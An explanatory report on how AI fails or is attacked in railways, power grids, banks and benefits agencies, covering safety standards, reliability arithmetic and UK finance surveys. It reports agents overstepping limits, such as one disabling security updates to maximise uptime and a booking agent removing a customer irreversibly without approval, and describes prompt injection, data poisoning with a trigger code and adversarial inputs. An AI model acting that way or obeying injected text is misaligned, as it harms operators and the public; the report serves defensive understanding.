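# AI failures and attacks in railways, energy, finance and public services

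## What AI does in public systems, and how it can fail or be attacked

Railways, power grids, banks and public agencies have run on software for decades. Most of that software follows rules that programmers wrote by hand, such as "if a train occupies this stretch of track, keep that signal red". Some of it now uses machine learning, the basis of nearly everything now called artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers give a program many past examples, such as photographs of intact and cracked rails or ten years of electricity use, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the examples. The result is called a model. A predictive model produces a number or a label, such as tomorrow's peak demand or "defect". A large language model, such as the kind behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a model with access to software tools, so it can change a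 record or send a payment as well as answer a question.

These models can be wrong, outsiders can tamper with them, and people can use AI to attack services that don't use it. A model can also fail when its code runs as written, which makes such failures different from ordinary software faults. The harm depends heavily on where the output goes. A bad forecast may be a nuisance if it appears on an engineer's screen, but it may be much worse if it directly controls a valve.

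### Infrastructure, safety and security

The systems at stake are usually called critical infrastructure. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, applies the term to systems whose disruption would significantly affect public safety, the economy, national security or essential services. Its examples are energy, water, transport, communications, health care and finance. They don't include benefits offices, though people who live on benefits would surely consider the payments essential.

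*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines the other basic terms. Nine agencies from seven countries agreed on the definitions in December 2025, including CISA, the FBI and the national cyber agencies of Britain, Germany and Australia. Operational technology (OT) means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The controller that moves a set of railway points is OT, unlike the website that sells the tickets, which is office IT. Banks and benefits offices have little OT apart from their lifts and door locks.

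Functional safety is the part of physical safety that depends on a control system working correctly. At a level crossing, for example, the barriers must be down before the train arrives, and any controller failure must stop the traffic. Security means protecting information and computers so that outsiders cannot read secrets, nobody changes data or programs without permission, and the system is available when people need it. A thief who copies a bank's customer files breaches its security without physically endangering anyone. Safety can also fail without an attack, as when an inspection model misses a cracked rail after a change of camera.

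Many organisations find it hard to distinguish AI safety from AI security. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports from a workshop with US officials, companies and researchers that this confusion makes both harder to manage. Responsibility within a company can also be unclear, and one participant called AI risk a "hot potato" among executives.

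### Where AI sits in a control system

Engineers often describe an industrial site using the Purdue Model, a stack of levels with machinery at the bottom and offices at the top. CISA and its partners listed example uses of AI at each level. An imaginary gas-fired power station can illustrate these levels.

Level 0 consists of field devices that sense or move, such as temperature probes and fuel valves. They contribute to AI mainly by supplying data that engineers use to train models. Level 1 consists of local controllers, small computers that keep a process steady, for example by adjusting the fuel to hold a turbine's speed. Some modern controllers run a lightweight predictive model that spots odd readings, balances load or helps keep the equipment in a known safe state.

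Level 2 is local supervision, the screens and software through which an operator monitors and controls one process. Predictive models at this level check for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator. Level 3 covers the whole site. Its databases store measurements over long periods, and models use them to predict when a part will need maintenance or to recommend an operating choice. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where staff plan, buy, keep records and analyse data from the plant. Language models and agents are mostly found at these levels, and sometimes work on data that the operator has exported from the control network.

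Two technical facts probably explain much of this division. Equipment near the bottom runs on strict timing that an AI system may not meet. Developers also usually build some randomness into language models, so the same question can get different answers, which is undesirable in a system that controls equipment such as valves.

The agencies' list includes both established and potential uses, so it doesn't show how much AI is in use today. Crichton and colleagues reviewed US government reports and other literature in 2024 and found no explicit example of generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) in OT. That may change, however. Equipment makers increasingly build AI into the devices they sell, such as models that predict how a grid's frequency will behave, and some of these devices need an internet connection. An operator can therefore introduce a model into the lower levels of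 an OT system by installing a replacement part.

### Four tasks, and who decides

An AI system advises when a person decides what to do with its output. It acts when the output takes effect without anyone's approval.

Railways have a well-established use for AI in finding track defects. Martin Frobisher, safety and engineering director of Network Rail, which owns Britain's main railway network, told MPs in the Transport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024) that inspection trains carry high-definition cameras that take many pictures a second. AI then picks out the defects, a job otherwise done by somebody walking the line. Passenger trains have started to do similar work. According to RailAdvent's *Use of damage assessment technology to be expanded across the East Coast* (2026), equipment on trains operated by LNER checks the overhead wires and the track and reports possible faults to engineers,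 who then intervene. AI also advises people at Lewisham station in London, where a camera system detects trespassers and passengers in distress so that people can respond faster, according to Network Rail's *Railway sets course for AI on journey to Great British Railways* (2026).

Grid operators forecast demand because they have to match generation to consumption continuously. Crichton and colleagues name this as a use of AI in the energy sector but don't specify how the forecast is then used. A forecast by itself is only advice. If scheduling software uses it to commit power stations to run without human review, the AI is acting, even though the model may be the same.

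Banks use AI to screen payments for fraud and to score credit. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Central Bank's supervision newsletter, covers both uses. In an annex, the ECB describes fraud models that run in real time and raise alerts for human investigators to follow up. These models are advisory. Credit scoring is mostly advisory too, although banks sometimes automate the granting of small retail loans.

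A benefits agency cannot check every claim in depth, so it may train a model on past claims that turned out to be wrong and use it to rank new ones. Caseworkers then check the claims at the top of the list. The model's role is formally advisory, because an official decides whether a claim is wrong, but if nobody reviews the ranking, it determines who is investigated. If payment stops during the check, the claimant goes without the money well before any official decides.

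Limiting AI to advice gives only partial protection, because the engineers who check its output catch false alarms far better than misses, unless some other inspection covers the same rail. An engineer can dismiss a false alarm by looking at the photograph, but gets no prompt to look when the AI misses a defect. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too much on AI can miss safety-critical information whenever the AI misses it. The agencies are more wary of AI that directly influences control, since trouble can escalate before the operators know about it.

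### Three routes to harm

In April 2024 the US government sorted the dangers of AI for critical infrastructure into three categories. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, listed them as attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in the design and implementation of AI. These categories still work, though they need to be broadened somewhat to cover AI agents.

**AI can fail without being attacked.** An often suspected cause is distribution shift, where conditions in use differ from the training data. For example, a camera model trained only on pictures of dry track may make worthless predictions in snow that look no different from good ones. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, a plan for guidance from the US standards institute NIST, suggest that plant-monitoring AI should include a check for conditions outside its "verified regions of validity". These regions are the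 conditions in which someone has checked the model, and nobody knows how well it works outside them.

Model drift is a loss of accuracy over time. For example, an electricity demand model trained before a town began installing rooftop solar panels gets a little less accurate each year. The banks the ECB describes do not let their models keep learning after deployment. This keeps the models stable, but it also means a fraud model cannot adapt to fraudsters' new methods until someone retrains it.

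Agents can also fail by meeting the literal wording of a goal but not its purpose, which specialists call specification gaming. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by agencies from five countries, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. The agent might disable security updates because they require a restart.

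Attackers can target an AI system through its inputs or its training data. An adversarial input is one altered so that the model misreads it. For instance, a patterned sheet over an object on a railway line might lead a camera model to label the object as gravel. Data poisoning corrupts the data the model is trained on. Suppose a dishonest insider labels several hundred fraudulent payments as legitimate, all with the same reference code. The model learns to treat payments with that code as legitimate, and later thefts that carry it go through.

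Prompt injection works on language models because they receive both their instructions and the material they process as text, and can confuse the two. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors, an attacker puts instructions in a phishing email, and an AI agent monitoring the inbox follows them and downloads malware.

What an attacker can do depends on what the AI has permission to do. The same agencies give the hypothetical example of a purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in the agent's workflow gets all of that access and can alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

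**Attackers can use AI against a system even if it contains none.** AI can help them find weak points, map a complicated network or make an intrusion harder to detect. These were concerns at the 2024 workshop, although Crichton and colleagues add that capable attackers already target infrastructure, so AI alone is not necessarily a new threat.

An agent can also do damage while carrying out a harmless request. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The agent also removed another customer from a waiting list, a step that its user had not explicitly approved and that it could not reverse. The stakes were tiny and the account is second-hand, but the incident did not require the gym to have any AI of its own. An operator that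 buys no AI avoids failures of its own models but is still exposed to failures of other people's.

A single event can combine several of these problems. Thapa and colleagues imagine a grid operator using an AI assistant that consults manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. The operator, tired and short of time, accepts it. Other tools reuse the false information, which delays the repair. The scenario involves prompt injection, data poisoning and human error under pressure. Thapa and colleagues rightly conclude that labels for types of attack are useful but do not explain why a local compromise becomes a problem for the whole system. The labels still matter for weighing evidence, because a test with doctored images does not measure an agent's skill at breaking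 into a network.

### The agencies' table of AI risks

CISA and its partners also drew up a table of known AI risks in OT, which reads as follows in condensed form.

| Risk | How it arises | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Attackers manipulate data, models or software; prompt injection adds to the usual weaknesses | Outages, safety risks, a spreading compromise |
| Data quality | Good sensor data are hard to collect across scattered sites; a central store can help attackers aim | Lower safety and availability |
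| Model drift | New data or a changed production process no longer match the training data | Lost productivity, lower safety and availability |
| Lack of explainability | Staff cannot trace why the model gave an output | Slower recovery, safety risks |
| Operator load | False alarms distract staff | Needless downtime, human error |
| Regulatory compliance | Rules are still changing, and AI decisions are hard to audit | Safety risks, financial losses |
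| Dependency | Staff lean on the AI and lose manual skills | Missed warnings, harder troubleshooting |
| Interoperability | AI and existing equipment use different protocols or data formats | Higher maintenance costs, harder recovery |
| Complexity | AI adds parts to the overall system | Safety risks, harder troubleshooting |
| Reliability | The AI errs, or invents a plausible falsehood | Unsafe conditions, damage, production halts, cascades |

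The agencies call the table non-exhaustive, and it contains no frequencies, so it lists only what experts think can happen. Surprisingly little of it concerns attackers, given that most of the agencies work in cybersecurity. One row covers cybersecurity, and the row on data quality touches on it. The other problems can all occur without an attack.

The row on operator load is easy to underrate, because even a model that sounds accurate can produce far more false alarms than correct alerts. Suppose a bank screens a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its model catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments. Investigators receive 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, or about eleven false alarms for every fraud caught. The ratio gets worse as the event gets rarer. This is why the agencies want operators to know how a system's false positives compare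 with the base rate, which is how often the event actually occurs.

The guidance is firmest on reliability, stating that language models and similar AI "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions in operational technology. It is less clear which systems count as "similar". The guidance also lists, among the uses of AI in local controllers, small predictive models that help maintain a known safe state, which is at least close to making a safety decision.

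## How AI failures differ from ordinary software faults

ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international dictionary of software engineering terms, gives engineers a standard way to describe how software goes wrong, from a mistake to its effect. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) uses four of its terms. An error is a human action, or an erroneous state of the system, that produces an incorrect result. A fault is the form the error takes in the software. A failure is the event in which the system stops performing a required function or performs it outside specified limits. A failure mode is how the failure appears.

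Suppose the barriers at a level crossing must start closing 30 seconds before a train arrives, but a programmer types 20 in the settings for express trains. The slip is the error, and the wrong setting is the fault. The fault has no effect until the summer timetable brings the first express, which arrives while the barriers are still moving. The train arriving before the barriers are down is the failure, and late closing is the failure mode. Once somebody changes the 20 to 30, everyone can agree that the setting is right.

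Suppose a camera model that inspects track misses a cracked rail in low winter sun. This may not be a failure in the dictionary's sense, because the contract may require the model to find only 95% of cracks, which allows for a miss. The fault is even harder to identify. The code that trains and runs the model does what its programmers intended, and nobody can say what the right value would be for any one of the millions of numbers set by training. The error may be that the developers collected too few winter photographs, but nobody had told them how many were enough.

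The thin training data can count as a fault under CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the European software standard for signalling and trains (EN 50716), whose definition includes any "abnormal condition that could lead to an error". Using the word this way would preserve the chain but make the word much less useful. An engineer who finds the 20 knows which trains will trigger the failure and that changing it to 30 will fix it, but one who finds that winter photographs are scarce doesn't know which trains will trigger the failure or what will fix it. Khlaaf's explanation is that the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

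AI systems also contain a lot of ordinary code, and the chain applies well to faults in that code. Khlaaf mentions a coding error that caused uncontrolled acceleration by producing "not a number" where a program needed a number. A failure in a system that contains AI may therefore have nothing to do with machine learning.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

Developers tend to use machine learning where they can't write the rules themselves. CENELEC says it is useful in railway software where truth tables and Boolean logic, which set out a required result for each combination of conditions, cannot fully express the requirements. For example, nobody can list every arrangement of pixels that amounts to a crack. Training examples replace the missing specification, but they define what the model should do only for those examples.

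This is a particular problem for safety work. In the technical report *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, warn that starting an AI project with vague goals can undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety. This is because engineers define a safety function by reference to its specification.

Training examples also don't fully determine how a model will behave. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this non-uniqueness, meaning that several models can fit the same data equally well and still behave differently in use. For example, two models might each find 97% of the cracks in a set of test photographs, one by responding to the shape of the crack and the other by responding partly to the rust streaks that usually surround it. They would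 give different answers on a clean, freshly cracked rail, and the railway can't tell from the test score which one it has bought. Xiao and colleagues describe their paper as connecting known ideas, which seems fair. Their inclusion of a 2025 blackout among recent AI failures is less convincing, because they attribute the blackout to automated control in general.

Dependence on data causes the most trouble for rare events. Training usually rewards a model for being right on average, so a model can be badly wrong about emergencies and still score well. If ten hours out of 100,000 in a grid's records come from emergencies, a model that gets all ten wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. ISO/IEC warns that adding more everyday observations can make this worse, because they move the model further from rare but real behaviour. Better training also can't fully make up for a missing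 measurement. If no sensor records the temperature of a cable joint, the model has no direct way to learn that hot joints fail.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that this matters most in a crisis, when one breakdown sets off another and conditions fall outside the range of the training data. They expect AI systems to fail to act, to repeat earlier responses that no longer suit the situation, or to behave erratically. They base this on existing literature, not on tests. They add that people under stress also misjudge more and notice less, so a fair comparison would be with people in the same conditions.

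### Wrong answers that look right

Ordinary programs often stop when something goes wrong, such as a missing file or a division by zero. Programmers also add stops on purpose. For the most critical railway software, CENELEC highly recommends failure assertion programming, in which the program checks at set points that its results meet stated conditions.

A learned classifier usually doesn't stop with an error when it gets an input it wasn't designed for. It gives any picture a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. If the only labels are "intact rail" and "cracked rail", a photograph of a cow gets one of the two, possibly with high confidence. Developers can add a check for strange inputs, but somebody has to decide what counts as strange. Errors in forecasts can be hard to notice too, because a predicted demand of 31 gigawatts looks as plausible as 36, and a check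 for impossible values will accept both. Language models can produce a whole paragraph that is plausible but false.

Drift makes a model worse while its code stays the same. ISO/IEC lists seasonal changes, unforeseen input from operators and new sensors among the causes. Drift is awkward for safety engineers because it has no starting event. Normal change control begins when somebody proposes a change, which leads to a review and new tests. A darker winter than last year's can cause drift without anyone proposing a change, so nothing prompts a test unless the operator has arranged regular ones.

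Adversarial inputs can work even when the change is very small. According to CENELEC, this is partly because models work from statistical correlations and not from causes. Another part of the reason is arithmetic, as a very simple model shows. Suppose the model multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "clear track" if the total is above zero. The picture has a million pixels, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001.

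An attacker who knows the weights lowers the brightness by 0.01 wherever the weight is positive and raises it by 0.01 wherever the weight is negative. Each pixel lowers the total by only 0.00001, but together the million pixels lower it by 10. Random noise of the same size moves the total by about 0.01, roughly a thousandth as much, because most of the small changes cancel out. To a person, both altered pictures look much like the original. Neural networks are more complicated, but many of them respond to small changes in a roughly similar way. Testing with random noise can therefore suggest that a model is stable when an attacker could easily change its output.

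Intruders usually need a software fault or somebody's password, and a supplier can patch the fault. An attack on an AI model can succeed even when the program does every calculation correctly, so there may be no faulty code to patch. Data poisoning can also be hard to find by inspecting the code, and an acceptance test will probably not include the input the attacker chose as a trigger.

### Repairs, explanations and unauthorised steps

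A programmer repaired the crossing by editing one number, whereas developers repair the crack model by adding winter photographs to its training data and retraining it. Retraining changes many of the model's numbers at once, and the model uses those same numbers for summer photographs, so the new model may fail on some cases that the old one got right.

An updated AI model can have a better average score than the old one and still fail on cases that the old one got right. Suppose the old model missed 500 of 10,000 test cracks and the new one misses 400. The new model may have found 250 cracks that the old one missed, but missed 150 that the old one found. If most of those 150 are on curved track, the railway has exchanged a known weakness for an unknown one. Rerunning old tests helps, as it does with ordinary software, but only for situations that the tests include. ISO/IEC lists the "non-separability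 of particular system behaviour" among the problems of verifying AI.

AI failures are also harder to explain. ISO/IEC points out that engineers can trace back through hand-written code to find how and why the program reached a decision. They can also trace each multiplication in a neural network, but they may still not find a reason expressed in terms of things like rails or cracks. Some tools highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer, but ISO/IEC cautions that an explanation can be clear and coherent and still be inaccurate or incomplete. Even decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions and are considered readable, quickly grow too large for a person to follow.

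A predictive model's failure is often easy to reproduce. A model that no longer learns will normally give the same answer to the same input, so an engineer who has the input can repeat the failure at will. But the input may be gone by the time anyone investigates, unless the operator has recorded it. An agent's failure is much harder to reproduce, because what the agent did may depend on every document it read, every reply from its tools, and some built-in randomness.

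Agents also differ from ordinary programs and forecasting models by choosing their own steps. A hand-written payment program can do only what its code specifies, so if no programmer wrote a routine for deleting the audit log, nobody needs to forbid it. An agent with general tools, such as a web browser or a command line, can put together sequences of actions that no developer considered. In a hypothetical example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent told to maximise uptime does so by disabling security updates, which its owner would never have authorised.

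Adding "never disable updates" to an AI agent's instructions may help, but it doesn't enforce the ban as a rule in ordinary code would. The instruction is text that influences the model's output. The agent's access rights determine what the computer will carry out, so an agent with the right to disable updates can still do so.

Safety engineers have long separated whether a system meets its goal from whether it is safe. Khlaaf gives the example of an automated car whose system requirement is to be in the correct lane for a turn. A separate safety requirement limits how sharply the car may force other road users to brake, accelerate or swerve when it enters a lane. The car could meet the first requirement and still cause a collision. Khlaaf therefore objects to treating an AI system as safe just because it does what its makers want. The objection is stronger for agents, which have more ways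 to achieve what their makers want.

### How safety standards earn trust in software

Most functional safety standards derive from IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission. Engineers who follow it list the hazards of a machine or plant and decide how much they must reduce each risk. They then give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 for functions whose failure would be most dangerous. EN 50716 uses the same levels for railway software and adds Basic Integrity below them.

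Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a relay or valve from how often similar parts have worn out. Software doesn't wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause and will recur until somebody changes the design, the procedures or another relevant factor. CENELEC says that nobody knows how to prove the absence of faults in reasonably complex safety software.

The standards therefore require evidence of how developers built the software. Under EN 50716, a team writes down the requirements, divides them among components, and records which code meets each requirement. The higher levels require more demanding techniques. One approved combination for SIL 3 and 4 includes defensive programming, in which the code checks for bad inputs, and diverse programming, in which developers write several different versions of the same function. The team measures how much of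 the code its tests have exercised, and people with a required degree of independence verify and assess the work. Khlaaf calls this approach production excellence.

Learned components fit some of these steps and not others.

| Step | With a learned component |
|---|---|
| List the hazards and set the SIL | Works as before, though tolerable failure rates are harder to set |
| Link each requirement to code | Fails, because training does not divide a requirement into parts |
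| Review the code | Works for the training program and the software that runs the model, but reveals little about the learned numbers |
| Measure test coverage | Possible for the code, but uninformative about the learned behaviour |
| Prove properties of the program | Equivalent methods were missing or unfinished in 2023 |
| Limit the effect of a change | Version control works, but retraining affects the whole model |
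| Have somebody independent assess it | Works, with less evidence to assess |

The simplest measure of test coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. In a program full of branches, high coverage takes many carefully chosen tests, and any branch they miss may hide a fault. But a neural network performs almost the same multiplications on every picture, so developers could report close to 100% coverage after testing a single photograph and have learned almost nothing about the network's faults.

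For reasons like these, CENELEC's table of techniques marks AI and machine learning "not recommended" at all four SILs and makes no recommendation either way at Basic Integrity. CENELEC names four challenges that it was not confident any technique then available or under development could solve: obtaining complete and accurate training data, verifying the trained software, validating a function that the model only approximates, and resisting adversarial inputs.

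An ISO/IEC report sorts AI into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards, such as a linear formula whose weights an engineer has chosen. Class II AI needs additional methods, and Class III AI had no known adequate methods when the report was published. Deep learning models are likely to be Class II or III, although the code libraries they run on may be Class I.

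ISO/IEC also grades AI by how a safety system uses it. The grades range from AI that can make automated decisions inside the safety function to AI that engineers have separated so thoroughly that it cannot affect that function. Existing standards are enough for separated AI of any class. Without that separation, the example scheme permits only models that finish learning during development. A model that keeps learning in service gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

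These documents are all changing, but none of the changes so far seems likely to settle the problem. EN 50716 replaced two older railway standards, and countries have until 30 October 2026 to withdraw national standards that conflict with it. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment from April, would add guidance on AI, including generative AI, but no new technical requirements. The comment period ended on 26 June. According to the Estonian standards body, EVS (2026), one of the amendment's aims is to acknowledge AI's potential in areas that are not safety-critical.

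The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still in force. IEC lists voting on part 1 of the third edition as closing on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. The ISO/IEC report on AI also remains current. ISO/IEC is preparing a series of technical specifications on the same subject, and the part containing examples was still a committee draft in April 2026. BSI, the British standards body, describes its scope as unchanged from the original.

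### Three hundred million hours

A railway could try to avoid the argument about methods by running a model long enough to measure its failure rate. For a safety function in continuous use, IEC 61508 ties each safety integrity level (SIL) to a rate of dangerous failures per hour. The highest rate it allows at SIL 4 is one in 100 million hours.

If failures occur independently at a true rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, the railway can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Showing with that confidence that the rate is below one failure per 100 million hours takes 300 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 trains running 20 hours a day accumulates 7.3 million hours a year, so it would need about 41 years. If one dangerous failure occurred in that time, the requirement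 would rise to about 474 million hours, or 65 years.

| Level | Weakest rate allowed | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 15 days |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 150 days |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 4 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 41 years |

The lower safety integrity levels (SILs) look achievable, at least for a large fleet, but the calculation assumes that somebody notices every dangerous failure and that future conditions resemble past ones. Either assumption can fail, because errors can be silent and conditions can drift. For example, fifteen days of operation in June may satisfy the formula for SIL 1 but provide very little evidence of how safe the system will be in January.

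The system also has to stay the same while the hours are counted. A retrained model is a different function, so on a strict reading the count goes back to zero. A railway that retrains once a year collects at most 7.3 million hours on any version. The best rate it could claim is about one failure in 2.4 million hours, which meets SIL 2 but not SIL 3. With monthly retraining, the best rate is about one in 200,000 hours, or SIL 1, however long the trains run.

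A railway can partly get around this by running the new model on old camera recordings, which takes far less time than the trains took to make them. This works best for a model that only labels pictures, provided that somebody knows the right labels. Recordings are a poor test of a model that drives the train, because different braking would have changed what the cameras saw. Developers who repeatedly use the same recordings to choose between versions will also gradually fit the model to those recordings, which makes the evidence weaker than it looks.

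IEC 61508 rates functions that act only in an emergency on a separate scale, based on failures per demand. The least strict limit at SIL 4 is one failure in 10,000 demands, so by the same formula, a test must cover 30,000 demands without a failure. For an obstacle detector, that means detecting 30,000 independent obstacles in realistic conditions without a miss, and railways have few real obstacles to test with.

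This arithmetic applies to ordinary software too. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that measuring such low failure rates would take an impractical amount of testing. They also doubted that several separately written versions of a program could solve the problem, because nobody can confirm by experiment, at such low rates, that the versions fail independently. On a strict reading, the count would also restart after an ordinary software patch.

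For ordinary software, engineers still have other evidence: readable requirements, code that they can analyse and sometimes prove correct, and tests with a meaningful measure of coverage. At SIL 3 and 4, EN 50716 also requires impact analysis during maintenance, in which engineers work out which parts of the software a change could affect. If they can show that a patch to the driver's display cannot affect the braking function, the earlier evidence about braking still counts. A suitable record in service can also serve as evidence. Engineers call software with such a record "proven in use", and IEC is revising its guidance on that argument for the third edition.

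This evidence has limits. CENELEC requires the same software techniques for SIL 3 as for SIL 4, although IEC 61508 sets failure rates ten times lower for SIL 4, so the techniques alone can't account for the difference. People trust the best ordinary software because of good engineering practice and long experience, but nobody has directly measured the failure rate that its SIL implies. Learned models lack much of the engineering evidence, and their failure rates are also hard to measure directly.

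### Differences of kind and of degree

Ordinary software can behave in most of the ways people associate with AI. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost hundreds of millions of dollars when a faulty deployment made its system send unintended but valid orders. Khlaaf gives the example of a race condition, in which two parts of a program use the same data at the wrong moment. Such a fault may appear only under rare, heavy load, and it can disappear when engineers slow the program down to look for it. A crack-detection model's failure is much easier to reproduce than a race condition if the photograph it examined has been saved.

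| AI failures involve | Nearest case in ordinary software | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| No complete specification | Written requirements that omit a case | Of kind, where nobody can state the rule |
| Plausible wrong output | A wrong formula that gives reasonable figures | Of degree |
| Dependence on data | A wrong track layout in a signalling system's data | Of degree |
| Change without new code | An old speed assumption after trains get faster | Of degree |
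| Sensitivity to small changes | A threshold that treats 49 and 50 km/h differently | Of degree |
| Attack without a bug | A false signal sent to a sensor | Of degree |
| Repair by retraining | A patch with side effects | Of kind, for large models |
| Failures that are hard to reproduce | A race condition | Of degree, and AI is sometimes easier |
| Failures that are hard to explain | Old code whose authors have left | Of kind, for large models |
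| Goals pursued by unauthorised means | A scheduling program that exploits a loophole | Of kind, for agents with general tools |

Several of these judgements are debatable. Signalling software, for example, depends heavily on data about the local track layout, and EN 50716 has a chapter on preparing such data. An engineer can check each entry against a plan of the track, but nobody can check the effect of one training photograph among a million in this way. The difference is large enough that some engineers might reasonably call it a difference in kind.

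A small change in input can abruptly change the output of an ordinary program as well as a learned model. Under CENELEC's guidance, testers of ordinary programs try values on and around the boundaries where this happens, which they can do because they know where those boundaries are. Nobody sets the boundaries in a learned model, so testers don't know in advance where to look. For a model that takes images, the space they would have to search has as many dimensions as the picture has pixels.

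The clearest difference between AI failures and ordinary software faults is that an AI model may have no explicit rule for investigators to check or correct. When ordinary software does something unexpected, investigators can usually compare its behaviour with what somebody meant it to do, even if the search takes months. If the requirement was wrong, they can write a better one. When a crack-detection model fails, there may be no better rule to write, and investigators can only report that the model misses more cracks under certain conditions. Largely for the same reason, it is difficult to fix one fault in isolation or explain a failure fully.

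Some systems that people call AI are much like ordinary software. A linear formula with three weights is a model under ISO/IEC's definition, but a competent engineer can check it in an afternoon. An agent that can only choose between two approved actions is closer to an ordinary program than to an agent that can use a command line. Conversely, some old banking systems have grown so large that nobody at the bank understands the whole program, and staff may be nearly as cautious about changing it as they would be about retraining a model.

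## Surveys and incident registers: how much AI is in use and how often it fails

Measuring how often AI fails requires a count of the systems in use as well as a count of failures. Ten failures in a year would be far more alarming among 20 systems than among 20,000. Surveys give a rough idea of how many organisations use AI and what they let it do, while public incident registers list cases where it went wrong. The two are hard to combine because surveys mostly count firms and registers mostly count events that reached the news.

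### What British financial firms let AI do

British finance has unusually detailed figures on AI use. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave, published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other providers responded, and 86% of them used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022.

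Some of that rise may come from differences in which firms answered. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported that the 2024 survey covered 118 firms. The regulators also changed some of the questions. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

The 86% also includes firms whose staff use a chatbot to summarise emails alongside firms whose model screens every payment. The answers about AI agents are more informative. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. DIGIT gives this breakdown of what the agents may do, and a firm can appear in more than one row.

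| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Press and legal summaries emphasised the 2%, which is two firms if all 105 answered. The 46% matters more for the difference between advising and acting, because an agent that carries out an action under preset rules probably does so without anyone approving that particular action. The rules may be very tight, though, and an agent that can only reset a password poses little danger to the financial system.

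Firms mostly use agents for office productivity and writing code. Only 16% use them for automated communication with customers, and 34% either do so or plan to within the next year. For each of the more sensitive tasks, such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers, no more than 9% use or plan to use agents. This is reassuring, but coding agents can still affect the same systems indirectly. If an agent introduces a bug into payment software and a reviewer misses it, payments can go wrong even at a bank that has no payment agent.

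The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) reported that 55% of AI use cases in the 2024 survey involved some degree of automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous. The 2026 figure is also 2%, but this doesn't show that autonomy has stayed the same, because the older figure is a share of use cases and the newer one is a share of firms. If 100 firms had 50 use cases each, 2% of use cases would be 100 use cases, which could all belong to two firms or be spread across every firm in the sample.

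### A few large users and a few large suppliers

The reported AI systems are concentrated in a small number of firms. Almost half the respondents had ten or fewer (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). The ten firms with the most systems had 43% of the total. They also had 62% of the systems rated "high materiality" (Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey*, 2026). Firms themselves give this rating to systems they consider especially important.

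About 7% of the systems had a high-materiality rating in 2026, down from 16% in 2024, but their absolute number rose, so the total number of reported systems must have at least doubled. The larger sample accounts for part of that growth, and the way firms count their systems may account for more. One bank may list fraud detection as a single system while another lists the eight models inside it. The published shares also imply that the ten biggest users rated about 10% of their systems as highly material, compared with about 5% for everyone else. Any percentage of systems in this survey therefore depends heavily on how those ten firms list their systems.

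With that caution, the figures on outside suppliers show a clear trend.

| Share supplied by third parties | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported AI systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality systems | Not given | 35% | 53% |

In 2024 firms bought their most important AI systems from outside suppliers about as often as their other systems, but by 2026 they did so considerably more often than for the rest. The spread of generative AI, which made up 56% of reported systems in 2026, is a likely reason, because few banks can train a large language model themselves.

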